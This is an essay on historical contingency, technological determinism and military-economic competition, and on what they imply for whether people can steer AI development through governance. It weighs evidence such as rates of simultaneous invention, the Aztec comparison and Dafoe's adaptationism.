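# Whether humanity can steer its long-run future, and what the answer means for AI governance

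## What it would mean for history to be beyond human control

People disagree about how much of humanity's long-run future we can steer through our decisions, and how much depends on pressures that nobody set up and nobody can switch off. The spread of farming shows how such pressures can work. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. Assadi (2025) observes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no one chose this path for humanity.

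### Free will and determinism are separate questions

In the farming story, people could freely decide whether to plant, fight or move on and still have no say over the combined result. In a letter from the *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels compared history to the way forces pushing in different directions combine into a single movement. He wrote that everyone obstructs everyone else, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". Engels also warned against concluding that individual wills count for nothing, since each contributes to the result.

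Physical determinism matters less than one might expect. It is the belief that any state of the world allows only one state at a later time. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a thesis on how to write the history of science, argues that it has almost no bearing on whether history could have gone differently in the sense historians care about. Picture a group of deterministic worlds that start out nearly alike. The small differences between them might grow, so that the worlds end up far apart, or they might shrink, so that every world arrives at about the same place. Physics fixes each step either way. Now take 28 June 1914. The fact that someone tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand that day doesn't settle whether he lived. One strict determinist can believe that the First World War might not have happened had he survived, and another can believe that it would have come anyway. They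 agree about physics and disagree about history. (Chance doesn't settle the matter either. It could operate at every step and the paths could still run together.)

They differ on contingency, the degree to which an outcome would have been different had particular events or choices been different. Convergence is the tendency of different starting points or choices to lead to the same outcome. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on which of several possible earlier events took place, so options close as time passes. Bouterse writes that if the history of science is contingent, the content of science in 2065 was much more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because a century of chances for it to develop differently had passed.

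Contingency comes in degrees, and MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put a number on it. Take some feature of the world, such as a custom, and some event that may have prolonged it. Let T be how long the feature lasts given the event, and ΔT the part of that time which it owes to the event. Then

persistence = T, and contingency = ΔT / T.

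Suppose a custom would have existed in periods two and three without the event, and the event adds periods one and four. Its persistence is 4 and its contingency is 2/4, or one half. A contingency of 1 means that the custom would never have existed without the event, and 0 means that the event made no difference to how long it lasted. ΔT is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the world in which the event didn't happen. The measure also doesn't depend on intent, so an accident such as a stray bullet can score as high as a deliberate act such as adopting a constitution.

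The usual explanation for why different paths would converge is a structural force, meaning a pressure, such as competition or an economic incentive, that pushes society one way whatever most individuals want. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that history is "not just the sum of all of our efforts". An effort to push society in one direction may meet resistance, sometimes of equal force. Dafoe points to Germany and Japan, which returned to roughly their prewar growth path within a decade of the Second World War. But most Germans and Japanese presumably wanted to recover, so their recovery is weak evidence of a force that overrides what people want. Farming is better evidence. Engels also believed in a structural force, and wrote to Bloch that amid all the accidents, the economic movement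 "finally asserts itself as necessary".

### Four conditions for steering an outcome

Steering the future requires four conditions in addition to contingency. The outcome must depend on what people choose (dependence), someone must be able to tell what each choice would lead to (foresight), those who want the outcome must be able to act together (coordination), and the effect must last (persistence). If any one of these is missing, people lack control, and the remedy depends on which one it is.

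An outcome can fail to depend on any one person's choices when the conditions for an invention are already in place. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that key insights about how to train neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, came well before they had much impact, apparently because computing was still too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and if one person had missed the breakthrough, another would probably have found it soon after. A researcher who refused to take part on principle would mostly have changed who got the credit. This argument is not a measurement, but it is plausible and fits the long delay.

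One failure of foresight is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have burdened companies with pointless duties and missed the real risk. Amodei has an obvious interest in excusing light early regulation, but the difficulty is real. Legislators can have the votes and the power to change the outcome without knowing what a law should require.

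Ice hockey is the classic case of a coordination problem. The economist Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, took it from a news report about a player whose brain was injured by an opponent's stick. Another player admitted that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but he did so because the others did. He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favoured such a rule when they voted in secret. So the players knew what they wanted and how to get it, but each still played without a helmet.

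The players' reasons for not wearing helmets call for different solutions. Some feared ridicule, which goes away once enough players wear helmets. Others thought a helmet would slow them down. In that case a player gains by leaving it off however many others wear one, so a promise isn't enough and someone has to enforce the rule. For the second kind of case, Schelling defines a number k, the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves together even if everyone else carries on as before. Sometimes k is modest, but sometimes no partial group is large enough. For example, if enough boats hunt whales without limit, the other whalers don't gain from holding back, however many of them do it.

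Japan's control over guns did not persist. The Tokugawa regime, which ruled for more than two centuries, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until (by the account Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours) the country had lost the technology. The rulers had a real choice, knew what they wanted from it, and could enforce it at home. Then in 1853 American steamships arrived with cannon to open Japan to trade, and Japan began modernising as fast as it could.

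Two hundred years is short compared with the future of a species. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord asks which effects of present actions would not fade over that longer period. Extinction is the obvious example because it is irreversible. Society might also have several long-term equilibria, or stable conditions it could settle into, and an early action might determine which one it reaches. The extreme case is lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes.

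### Control over what, and by whom

People may have no control over whether something happens but a good deal over when it happens, what form it takes and who benefits, so asking only whether anyone can stop it is usually too coarse. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay on understanding the inner workings of AI systems, Amodei calls the technology's progress "inexorable" but insists that the order in which companies build things, the uses they choose and the details of the rollout can all be changed: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which makes sense only if its arrival is still a matter of choice. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes the inevitability story itself as a narrative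 that technology "prophets" promote along with the idea that only they can keep humanity safe. The story is certainly convenient for companies that build AI, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

Control over the timing of a development can matter a little or a lot. Researchers worried about AI safety developed a method of training AI systems on human feedback, which then helped to make chatbots useful products. Dafoe suggested to 80,000 Hours that without them, the market might have produced the same result perhaps two years later. If that guess is right, their work only made this happen sooner, and whether it did any good depends on what else changed because of the earlier arrival.

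People can sometimes choose a technology's form for decades before losing that choice. Britain at first had small local power stations, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited British ideas of local democracy. Nobody was deciding whether to have electricity, but the local form lasted until around the Second World War, when, as Dafoe retells it, the extra cost became too much and the country moved to a national grid. As for who benefits, Dafoe notes in the handbook chapter *AI Governance* that technologies with very wide uses, such as steam engines and electricity, tend to raise total wealth while moving it between groups and countries. Economists overwhelmingly expect AI to produce enough to make everyone better off. Whether the winners share that wealth is a separate decision, which remains to be made even if the technology was always coming.

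It also matters whose control is in question. A hockey player can decide only whether to wear a helmet himself, while the league can require every player to wear one. In the neural network case, dependence fails for a single researcher, but the argument doesn't show that it would fail for all researchers and their funders acting together. Many claims that a technology is inevitable turn out to mean that it is inevitable unless nearly everyone cooperates to prevent it, which makes the problem one of coordination rather than dependence. Conversely, if the First World War depended on one assassination, then one person altered the century, but it would be odd to say that this person, or humanity, was steering it.

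Control by humanity also does not have to mean control by most people. Assadi counts a future as chosen if it lies within the range of bargains that the dominant actors could have struck beforehand. For example, a small group might decide what goals to give to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do almost all human work as well as or more cheaply than people), and those goals might then shape everything that followed. By this standard, humanity would have chosen its future, even if most people did not notice.

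### Where the main positions disagree

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society strongly, or both. Its strong versions deny dependence, on the grounds that inventions arrive when their preconditions do. Another strand is about foresight. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Dafoe discussed with 80,000 Hours, wrote of people inventing one thing after another and ending up adrift on a "sea of unintended consequences". Social constructivists oppose the determinists and affirm dependence, arguing that people's interests, ideas and decisions shape which technologies arise and what form they take. They point out that the early makers of bicycles and aeroplanes had competing visions of the finished machine, and that nobody could have known which would win.

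Writers who stress competition can accept nearly all of that at the scale of a workshop or a town. They doubt that people can coordinate well enough to make their choices last. On this view, people choose all the time, but competition determines which choices survive. A community can go its own way as long as no rival with more powerful technology comes for its land or markets, as Japan's rulers did for about two centuries.

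The moral arc is the claim that history tends towards justice in the long run. It is an optimistic claim of convergence. Particular choices may speed up progress or set it back, but setbacks don't last, so humanity could end up somewhere good without anyone steering it. A softer version says that history tends towards justice only because people keep working for it, and that version requires dependence and coordination, like any other plan. Believers in historical contingency hold that history depended on events and choices that could have gone differently. They affirm dependence and often persistence. People who want to believe in human control tend to adopt this view, but I think they do so too quickly, because a history made entirely of accidents would be contingent and still under nobody's control.

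AI governance is the set of laws, norms, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Dafoe also uses the term normatively, for the aspiration that these arrangements promote good decisions, and stresses that they include much more than acts of government. Every such arrangement is an attempt to steer, so its success depends on the same four conditions. Amodei, for example, proposes that outside testers must examine the most powerful models and that the government may block the dangerous ones. This works only if the tests can identify the dangerous models, if blocking one changes what the world gets and not merely who supplies it, if rival developers face similar limits, and if the rule survives the next few years of very fast technical change. Misjudging these conditions does harm whether people overestimate or underestimate their control. Dafoe warned on 80,000 Hours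 against giving people who want to shape history a naive model of what is possible, since they will spend their effort where structural forces cancel it out. Constructivists, as Dafoe also reported, object that describing AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the agency to imagine it differently.

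## Whether technology follows a fixed course

Some readers of Marx take him to mean that machines determine what kind of society people live in. Little (2010), in *New Contributions to the Philosophy of History*, traces this reading to Marx's view that the forces of production, which include tools and machines, change the relations of production, meaning roughly who owns what and who works for whom. The economist Robert Heilbroner later defended a different claim, that technology itself develops in a fixed sequence. Every society that develops technologically would then go through the same stages, with the steam mill coming after the hand mill. Technological determinism combines these two claims, but a person can accept one without the other. For example, railways may have transformed every country that built them even if their construction was not inevitable.

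Some determinists of the 1960s to the 1980s wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Langdon Winner called it autonomous. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. Gano (2014), in *The Soft Megamachine*, explains that Mumford's related term "megamachine" refers to regimented human capacities, so this machine consists largely of people. Jacques Ellul used *la technique* to mean the way whatever works best takes over. In his view, people do choose, but under pressure, and *la technique* determines what they choose.

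The social constructivists, a later generation of historians and sociologists, studied in detail how particular technologies came about. They could not find this force, only people making decisions and often running into dead ends. Dafoe started a doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for such work, hoping to explain long-run trends in technology. He recalled to 80,000 Hours that people in the department called this technological determinism, a term scholars mostly applied to their opponents, and told him it was a straw man that no serious scholar believed.

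### Four kinds of determinism, and the question of scale

Dafoe replies that "determinism" covers several claims, some of them hard to deny. The mildest is technological politics, the idea that people pursue political goals through how they design technology. Paris built long straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Winner argued that nuclear power favours authoritarian government because it needs central control and strict security, while wind and solar power allow local control. A constructivist can accept this, since people still make the decisions.

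Technological momentum is the inertia of a system that people have already built. Once a city has spread out around the car, it is hard to give it a dense, walkable centre. Momentum limits later choices but makes early ones matter more, so it gives little support to the view that the course was fixed from the start. Dafoe counts the unintended consequences that Winner described as another strand.

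The controversial claim is that technology develops autonomously, along a path that nobody directs. Of the four claims, only this one would make the course of technology fixed. Dafoe cites long-run trends as evidence. Transistor density has grown so regularly (Moore's law) that engineers could predict it years ahead. The deeper archaeologists dig, the simpler the societies they find. It is hard to imagine nuclear power being developed before coal power.

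Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on the scale they study. Those who study conversations and decisions in detail tend to conclude that individuals and ideas matter most, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to become determinists. Brey (2003) similarly finds that technology studies, which works mainly at the small scale, is hard to link to theories of modern society, which work at the large scale.

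Dafoe defends the large-scale view by imagining a science of waves. One group of scientists studies how wind ripples the water, and another studies the waves made by thrown rocks. Then someone notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and lowest when it is on the horizon, and finds the same pattern worldwide. This "Moon determinist" can't explain how the Moon moves water, but the other scientists would still be wrong to dismiss the pattern, because the Moon does cause the tides.

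The tide analogy refutes the objection that a pattern can't be real unless we can see it at work up close, but it doesn't show that the patterns in the history of technology are like the tides. Someone who thinks the Moon causes the tides can test the theory on any coast, every day. Historians have only one planet to study, and since about 1500 very few societies on it have developed without contact with the others. Some trends may also be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects rivals to double their transistor density will plan to do the same. Dafoe accepts that the lack of a mechanism is a real challenge, and he proposes military and economic competition as a candidate.

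### The argument that the future is already written

The writer Kevin Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that nothing short of a time machine could prove the course of technology inevitable. Kelly offers three substitutes. Trends hold steady despite attempts to shift them, continents with little or no contact developed technologies in the same order, and different people keep making the same invention independently. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, build the most forceful recent case for determinism on the last two. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their argument has five steps:

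1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody can make a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. So humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses.
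5. AI that replaces workers is far more useful than AI that assists them, so the full automation of work is inevitable.

They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the barriers only delay it.

Their critics accept that inventions depend on earlier ones. In the reply *Technocalvinism*, Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, agrees that the internet could not have come before the Industrial Revolution. But a list of prerequisites rules out some orders and leaves many others open. A cake needs flour and eggs, and it doesn't matter which you buy first. Drago observes that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, so defences against cyberattack need not wait for better attacks. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car. The argument from the tree of dependencies therefore relies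 heavily on the evidence in the next two steps.

### How often inventors duplicate one another

Different people have sometimes invented the same thing at almost the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, neither knowing of the other, found that aluminium oxide dissolves in molten cryolite and that an electric current then separates out the metal. The world still makes its aluminium this way. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted papers to the American patent office for nearly identical telephones on the same day in February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that such multiple discoveries were the norm in science and that discoveries made only once needed a special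 explanation.

Scholars have long collected cases of independent discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, and according to Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with others to reach 1,546. But a list of duplicates can't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. The economist Matt Clancy makes this point in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the evidence, and looks instead for studies that start from a whole population of ideas.

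Structural biology provides one of the best records of how often researchers duplicate each other's work. Researchers normally deposit a protein's structure in a shared database, in confidence, before they publish it. The database therefore records almost every finished project, including those that were beaten to publication, and Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could count how often two teams had worked on the same thing. Another study used an old American rule that gave a patent to whoever invented first, which meant the patent office had to investigate when two groups applied for the same invention. The history of great inventions is harder to survey than small academic projects, but Potter (2025) attempted it in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and searched the history of each one for rivals. An earlier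 description counted only if the device could plausibly have worked, and Potter tried to exclude copies. Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, for example, didn't count, because Hancock started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

| What the researchers examined | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Academics' research projects, from a 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
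| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patent applications, from disputes over who was first | 0.02% |
| US patents that someone reinvents within a decade | 8% at most |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970: a rival description, attempt or success | 55% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970: a rival success or near-success | 38% |

Importance probably explains most of the enormous gap between the top and bottom of the table. Many people work on a problem when they can see that the answer will matter. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved also received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

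Clancy turns these rates into a rough estimate of what would happen if a discoverer had never tried. Suppose that each year there is a probability p that someone else publishes the same idea. The chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is

(1 − p)²⁰.

If p is 2 or 3%, an ordinary paper has a 54 to 67% chance of staying unwritten for two decades. If p is 10%, Clancy's guess for an important idea, the chance falls to 12%. This calculation assumes that p stays the same every year, and nobody knows whether it does. Still, it explains how both sides can find evidence for their view. Clancy concludes that the trunk of the tree of knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

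Potter doubts that this last risk is large, because the list of major inventions includes some that people valued only later and the rate of duplication is still high. Potter calls this weak evidence. The rate also changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for chemical, mechanical and electrical inventions. These results are the best numerical evidence for determinism.

Even so, they fall short of Merton's claim. For about 118 of the 190 inventions, or 62%, Potter could find no second success or near-success. A determinist could fairly answer that many potential duplicates never got started, because people who hear that a problem is solved stop working on it. This must be partly true, but the sample is also biased toward duplicates, because historians find more forgotten rivals for the telephone than for a minor valve, and Potter sometimes couldn't tell whether two inventors had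 worked independently. The sample also omits any useful device that people could have built in 1850 but never thought of, since it includes only things that somebody invented.

### Timing, form and use

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that an invention didn't depend on one inventor, but weaker evidence that it had to come when it did. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Other inventions came long after they became possible. In a passage that the newsletter (Roughly) Daily reproduces, Potter describes how the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. The economic historian Joel Mokyr lists further cases in a draft chapter (Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*). Societies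 that could have made wheelbarrows, spectacles, barbed wire or anaesthetics went without them for a long time because nobody had thought of them. Two people may have an idea in the same year because it has just become possible, or because something has just drawn attention to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a technology's form is fixed. Hall and Héroult used the same chemistry, and the two telephones were nearly identical, but Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons built different types of steam turbine within two years of each other. Some problems probably allow more solutions than others. There may be only one cheap way to extract aluminium from its ore, while an engine or a city can be built in many workable ways.

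Duplicate inventions are no evidence that a technology's wide use is inevitable. Kelly, on the blog The Technium, distinguishes two things that people mean when they call a technology inevitable. The trivial meaning is that somebody will sooner or later build a prototype of almost anything that can be built, including jetpacks and glow-in-the-dark cats. The other is that the technology will be widely adopted, which most such inventions are not, because they work badly or nobody wants them. This concession carries more weight because Kelly is a determinist.

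Mokyr thinks that the lists of simultaneous inventions answer the wrong question altogether. Every inventor starts from background knowledge, and people who invent the same thing at the same time nearly always share it. Bell and Gray had both learned about electricity. Their race shows that telephones come quickly to a society that understands electricity, but it can't show that a society must come to understand electricity. Mokyr separates three points at which things could have gone differently:

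- the knowledge of nature might not have emerged
- people might have had the knowledge without turning it into a technique
- they might have had the technique and not adopted it

Mokyr believes that if the West had never discovered electricity, no other culture would ever have made a light bulb. He also thinks that without the West, humanity would probably never have had antibiotics or digital computers.

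The argument for that conclusion is much too weak to support it. The best determinist answer is that electricity was there to be found, as America was. Mokyr accepts that some other European would have made the voyage if Columbus had stayed at home. He also admits that scientific knowledge doesn't look like just a convention, since aeroplanes built on it fly every time. A civilisation with curious people and a few centuries might discover the same regularities in a different way. Nobody can run that experiment, though wars have created small versions of it.

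During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped reading each other's work. Clancy recounts that the share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart every year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and no one in the United States could help, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Still, the reunion seems not to have transformed mathematics. The total number of papers and the citations to them changed little, perhaps because the most important results had already crossed the border or because both sides had found them. This fits the view that the main course of discovery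 is hard to change while the details are accidental, but those mathematicians had all inherited the same basic mathematics. To meet Mokyr's objection, a determinist needs evidence from societies that had shared almost nothing.

### The Aztecs and the wheel

Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, because societies that developed separately arrived at many of the same technologies and institutions. Their main example is the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on a grid around public squares, used the concept of zero, wove and dyed cotton, traded with currency and built in monumental stone. Each had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues also note that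 civilisations far apart independently developed metallurgy, writing, bureaucratic states and the wheel. They compare these civilisations to vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved very similar eyes separately.

This is the strongest step in the argument. No one planned the resemblance, and it extends to institutions as well as tools. But the resemblance is only broad, and much depends on which features are compared. Both societies had grids and tax collectors, but only one had ships that could cross the Atlantic. If both were following the same course, they had reached very different points after the same length of time, so the essay's example at least doesn't support the idea that the timing is fixed.

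The wheel is an awkward item to include because, as Drago points out, people in Mesoamerica knew about it and put it on children's toys but didn't use it for carts or for making pots. The Maya even built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles to use on them. The usual explanation is that the region had no animals suitable for pulling a cart. This is a good determinist answer because it explains the lack of carts by local conditions rather than free choice. Drago isn't convinced, because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts themselves, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

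Drago may be right about the handcarts, though it is hard to know how useful they would have been on steep ground or forest paths. People in Mesoamerica did invent the wheel, as a determinist would expect, but the societies that had it went centuries without putting it to its most important uses. Whether the reason was geography or custom, having the technology did not determine what people did with it.

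Drago gives more counterexamples, of uneven quality. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. People lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed a state and coordinated in other ways. The machine and the concrete show that societies can lose a technology, which counts against the idea that technology advances steadily. But both eventually came back in some form, so a determinist who cares only about where technology ends up can dismiss them. The stateless societies are better evidence of real alternatives, although Drago's explanation, that they lacked the competition that produces states, is one a determinist could also give.

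The comparison with eyes also supports both views. Evolution produced the camera eye more than once, but it also produced spiders with eight eyes, and millions of species survive by very different means. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if we could replay the history of life, it would come out radically different. Clancy applies this thought experiment to technology in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* and finds arguments on both sides. In Gould's favour, most technologies combine older ones, and there are so many possible combinations that inventors have explored only part of them, rather haphazardly. A design that gets an early lead, often by luck, then attracts the money and talent that keep it ahead. On the other side, only a small share of the possible combinations may be useful, many routes may lead to the same laws of nature, and human inventors can look ahead in a way that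 evolution can't. Clancy concludes that people can probably do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to turn up eventually.

If Clancy is right, the evidence supports at most one of the three claims in the fourth step of the argument. Roughly the same major technologies may be developed, but nothing in the evidence implies that this would happen "in roughly the same order" or "in roughly the same way".

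### Whether anything could refute the thesis

Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues have made their view impossible to disprove. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once conditions allow, but later say that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. This lets them set aside nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would come slowly. Drago worries that they can always judge whether a technology's advantage was decisive by looking at whether people developed it.

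In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas imagines a determinist who responds to every society that took a different path by denying that it was a "true" technological civilisation. Without a principled test of which societies count, this excludes contrary evidence arbitrarily.

The charge that determinism can't be tested is true of its loosest version. "People will only delay the inevitable" sets no deadline, so no outcome could prove it wrong. A determinist could make a testable forecast by saying in advance which technologies offer large, fast advantages that nothing else provides, and how soon after they become feasible several groups will have them. Barnett and colleagues go part of the way, because "unique" and "irreplaceable" can be judged before the outcome. Their claim about simultaneous discovery is also testable, and Potter's count in effect tested it. Finding rivals for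 only five inventions in a hundred would have been strong evidence against determinism, but the count found them for more than half.

Drago also offers positive evidence that technology can be steered. Renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments and investors funded it because they worried about the climate, and it is now competitive on cost. This strategy is called differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive first. Drago's other main case is the Apollo programme. The American government wanted people on the Moon, and ordinary economic incentives would not have put them there for decades. The programme also gave the makers of integrated circuits an early and reliable customer.

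Dafoe gives the best determinist answer to the energy example, though he is speaking about such cases in general. He suspects that people often overstate path dependence in technology. Some paths were more viable than others, and if society had invested early in another, the costs and benefits would probably have led it back. On that view, subsidies made solar power cheap some years sooner, but it would probably have become cheap without them. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that steering is difficult even where it is possible, because someone has to identify two viable paths, which is knowledge a business would pay for, and then predict which one will have better consequences. Yet he calls differential development a very important idea and thinks work on AI safety is a good example of it. Getting a safety technology such as the seatbelt even a few years earlier can matter a great deal.

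### From invention to full automation

In the last step of their argument, Barnett and colleagues turn from the history of technology to the future of work. They assume that a machine can in principle do any task. In their example, a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They apply the same reasoning to almost every job and conclude that companies that replace workers will beat companies that merely equip them, and that a country that refuses the technology will fall behind.

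The earlier steps don't directly support the claim of full automation, which is about technology being used on the largest possible scale. Hall and Héroult's simultaneous discovery shows that a process for making aluminium was going to exist by about 1890, but not how much aluminium people would buy. The case for full automation rests instead on the premises about cost and competition. Those premises may well be true, but their truth doesn't depend on simultaneous discovery. Relying on them makes the conclusion much less certain than the image of water running downhill suggests.

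Drago thinks people could still build AI that makes workers more productive and does as much for the economy as AI that replaces them. One reason is that few researchers can push the field forward, so their preferences affect what gets built. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and raised the offer when the researcher refused. The other reason is that people whose jobs are at risk will want tools that keep them competitive. The market for such tools is strongest now, while ordinary people still have wages to spend.

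The determinist has good answers to both. A shortage of talent lasts only until there is more talent or AI does the research. Workers who want to keep their jobs usually don't decide whether those jobs are automated. An accountant may gladly pay for software that makes her twice as fast, but her employer will compare her and that software with software that needs no accountant. Drago's argument is strongest on timing, because if tools for workers need customers with wages, that path may be open only for a limited period.

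Keller's reply in *Water Above the Ocean* is more interesting because Keller is a self-described technodeterminist. Keller believes that how a society produces things shapes it deeply. For example, growing rice requires neighbours to coordinate irrigation, while a family can grow wheat alone, and societies that farmed with ploughs became more patriarchal than those that used hoes, where physical strength mattered less. But Keller rejects the comparison of technology's course to water running down a valley. Water runs downhill, but much of it sits in lakes, clouds and glaciers, some of it for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish live without much of modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult.

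Barnett and colleagues could reply that their claim was a first approximation, and that a few exceptions don't change the overall course of technology. The Amish also live inside a rich and peaceful country that leaves them alone. Keller partly concedes this, noting that stronger neighbours would have conquered them in a feudal age. So the exceptions show that some groups can hold out under favourable conditions, but they don't show that the whole world could.

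Keller's other argument, that how a change happens matters, holds even if the end point is fixed. Britain was too small and its empire too expensive for it to keep America, Canada, Australia and India for ever. All four were going to become independent, but they did so in very different ways. Canada and Australia took over power slowly and peacefully. In India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. America fought a war, and Keller credits the priorities of its founders in the 1780s for free-speech protections that remain unusually strong. The bare fact that each colony became independent leaves out most of what mattered to the people living there. *The future of AI is already written* offers no answer to this argument beyond the belief that automation will turn out so well that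 sooner is better.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how fast the process moves. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as a large language model, from building products with it, such as an AI code editor, and both from the slow process of people adopting those products and adapting to them. Testing what a model can do doesn't show whether a product is useful. In O'Reilly's summary of the argument, the pace of technological change depends on adoption, which is slowed by economic, social and infrastructural limits.

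If that is right, "whoever builds it first" has less power than the determinist supposes, because firms, professions, courts and legislatures will make years of decisions before a capable model leads to an automated economy. In *ai is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that a technology can take effect gradually and still be completely different in kind from earlier ones. The objection is sound, since no earlier machine could take over every task, even in principle, and a history of technologies that left people with other work may be a poor guide to one that doesn't.

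A determinist can even accept that adoption is slow. Electricity took decades to spread and met every obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, yet today hardly any community that can get it goes without. Slow diffusion gives people more time to shape a technology and more chances to notice mistakes. Whether they can use that time to refuse the technology, or to keep a version that costs more than the alternative, depends on what happens to those who refuse while their rivals go ahead.

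## How competition produces changes that nobody chose

Groups that refuse a useful technology tend to lose resources to groups that adopt it. Allan Dafoe thinks this explains much of long-run history, and he calls the thesis military–economic adaptationism. Opponents of determinism used to say that technology doesn't force anyone to do anything and merely opens a door. Dafoe agreed when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, but added that military and economic competition "forces us through". The argument has five steps:

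1. A new technology makes a new way of living possible. Most groups are free to ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more food, money or military strength.
3. That group grows, or takes land and customers from its neighbours.
4. The neighbours either adopt the technology or lose the resources that their own way of living depends on.
5. In both cases the technology spreads, whatever people think of it.

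Competition can spread a technology even if nobody wants the result. The first group to adopt it may have wanted only a better harvest, and the last may adopt it despite hating it. Competition gives determinists the mechanism that Dafoe's comparison with the Moon and the tides lacked.

Competition leaves people more freedom in some matters than in others. Two people who want to make a new kind of art can make it. If they want it to spread everywhere, they will need money, and other groups will have to tolerate it. A whole way of living needs land, food and capital, so it competes economically with other societies, and sooner or later it has to deal with a hostile neighbour. Dafoe calls these constraints layers of selection. His doctoral thesis places the military and economic layers above culture and psychology, and the environment above them all, since a society can beat all its rivals and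 still ruin the land it lives on.

Wars are rare in any one person's life, so a historian who studies daily decisions will seldom see military competition at work. Dafoe explains this by vicarious selection, in which groups anticipate competitive pressure and adapt before it strikes. He took the idea from a historian of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel, where a bad design does little harm, instead of building aeroplanes and seeing which ones crash. Similarly, a government can study a neighbour's new artillery and reform its army without first losing a war.

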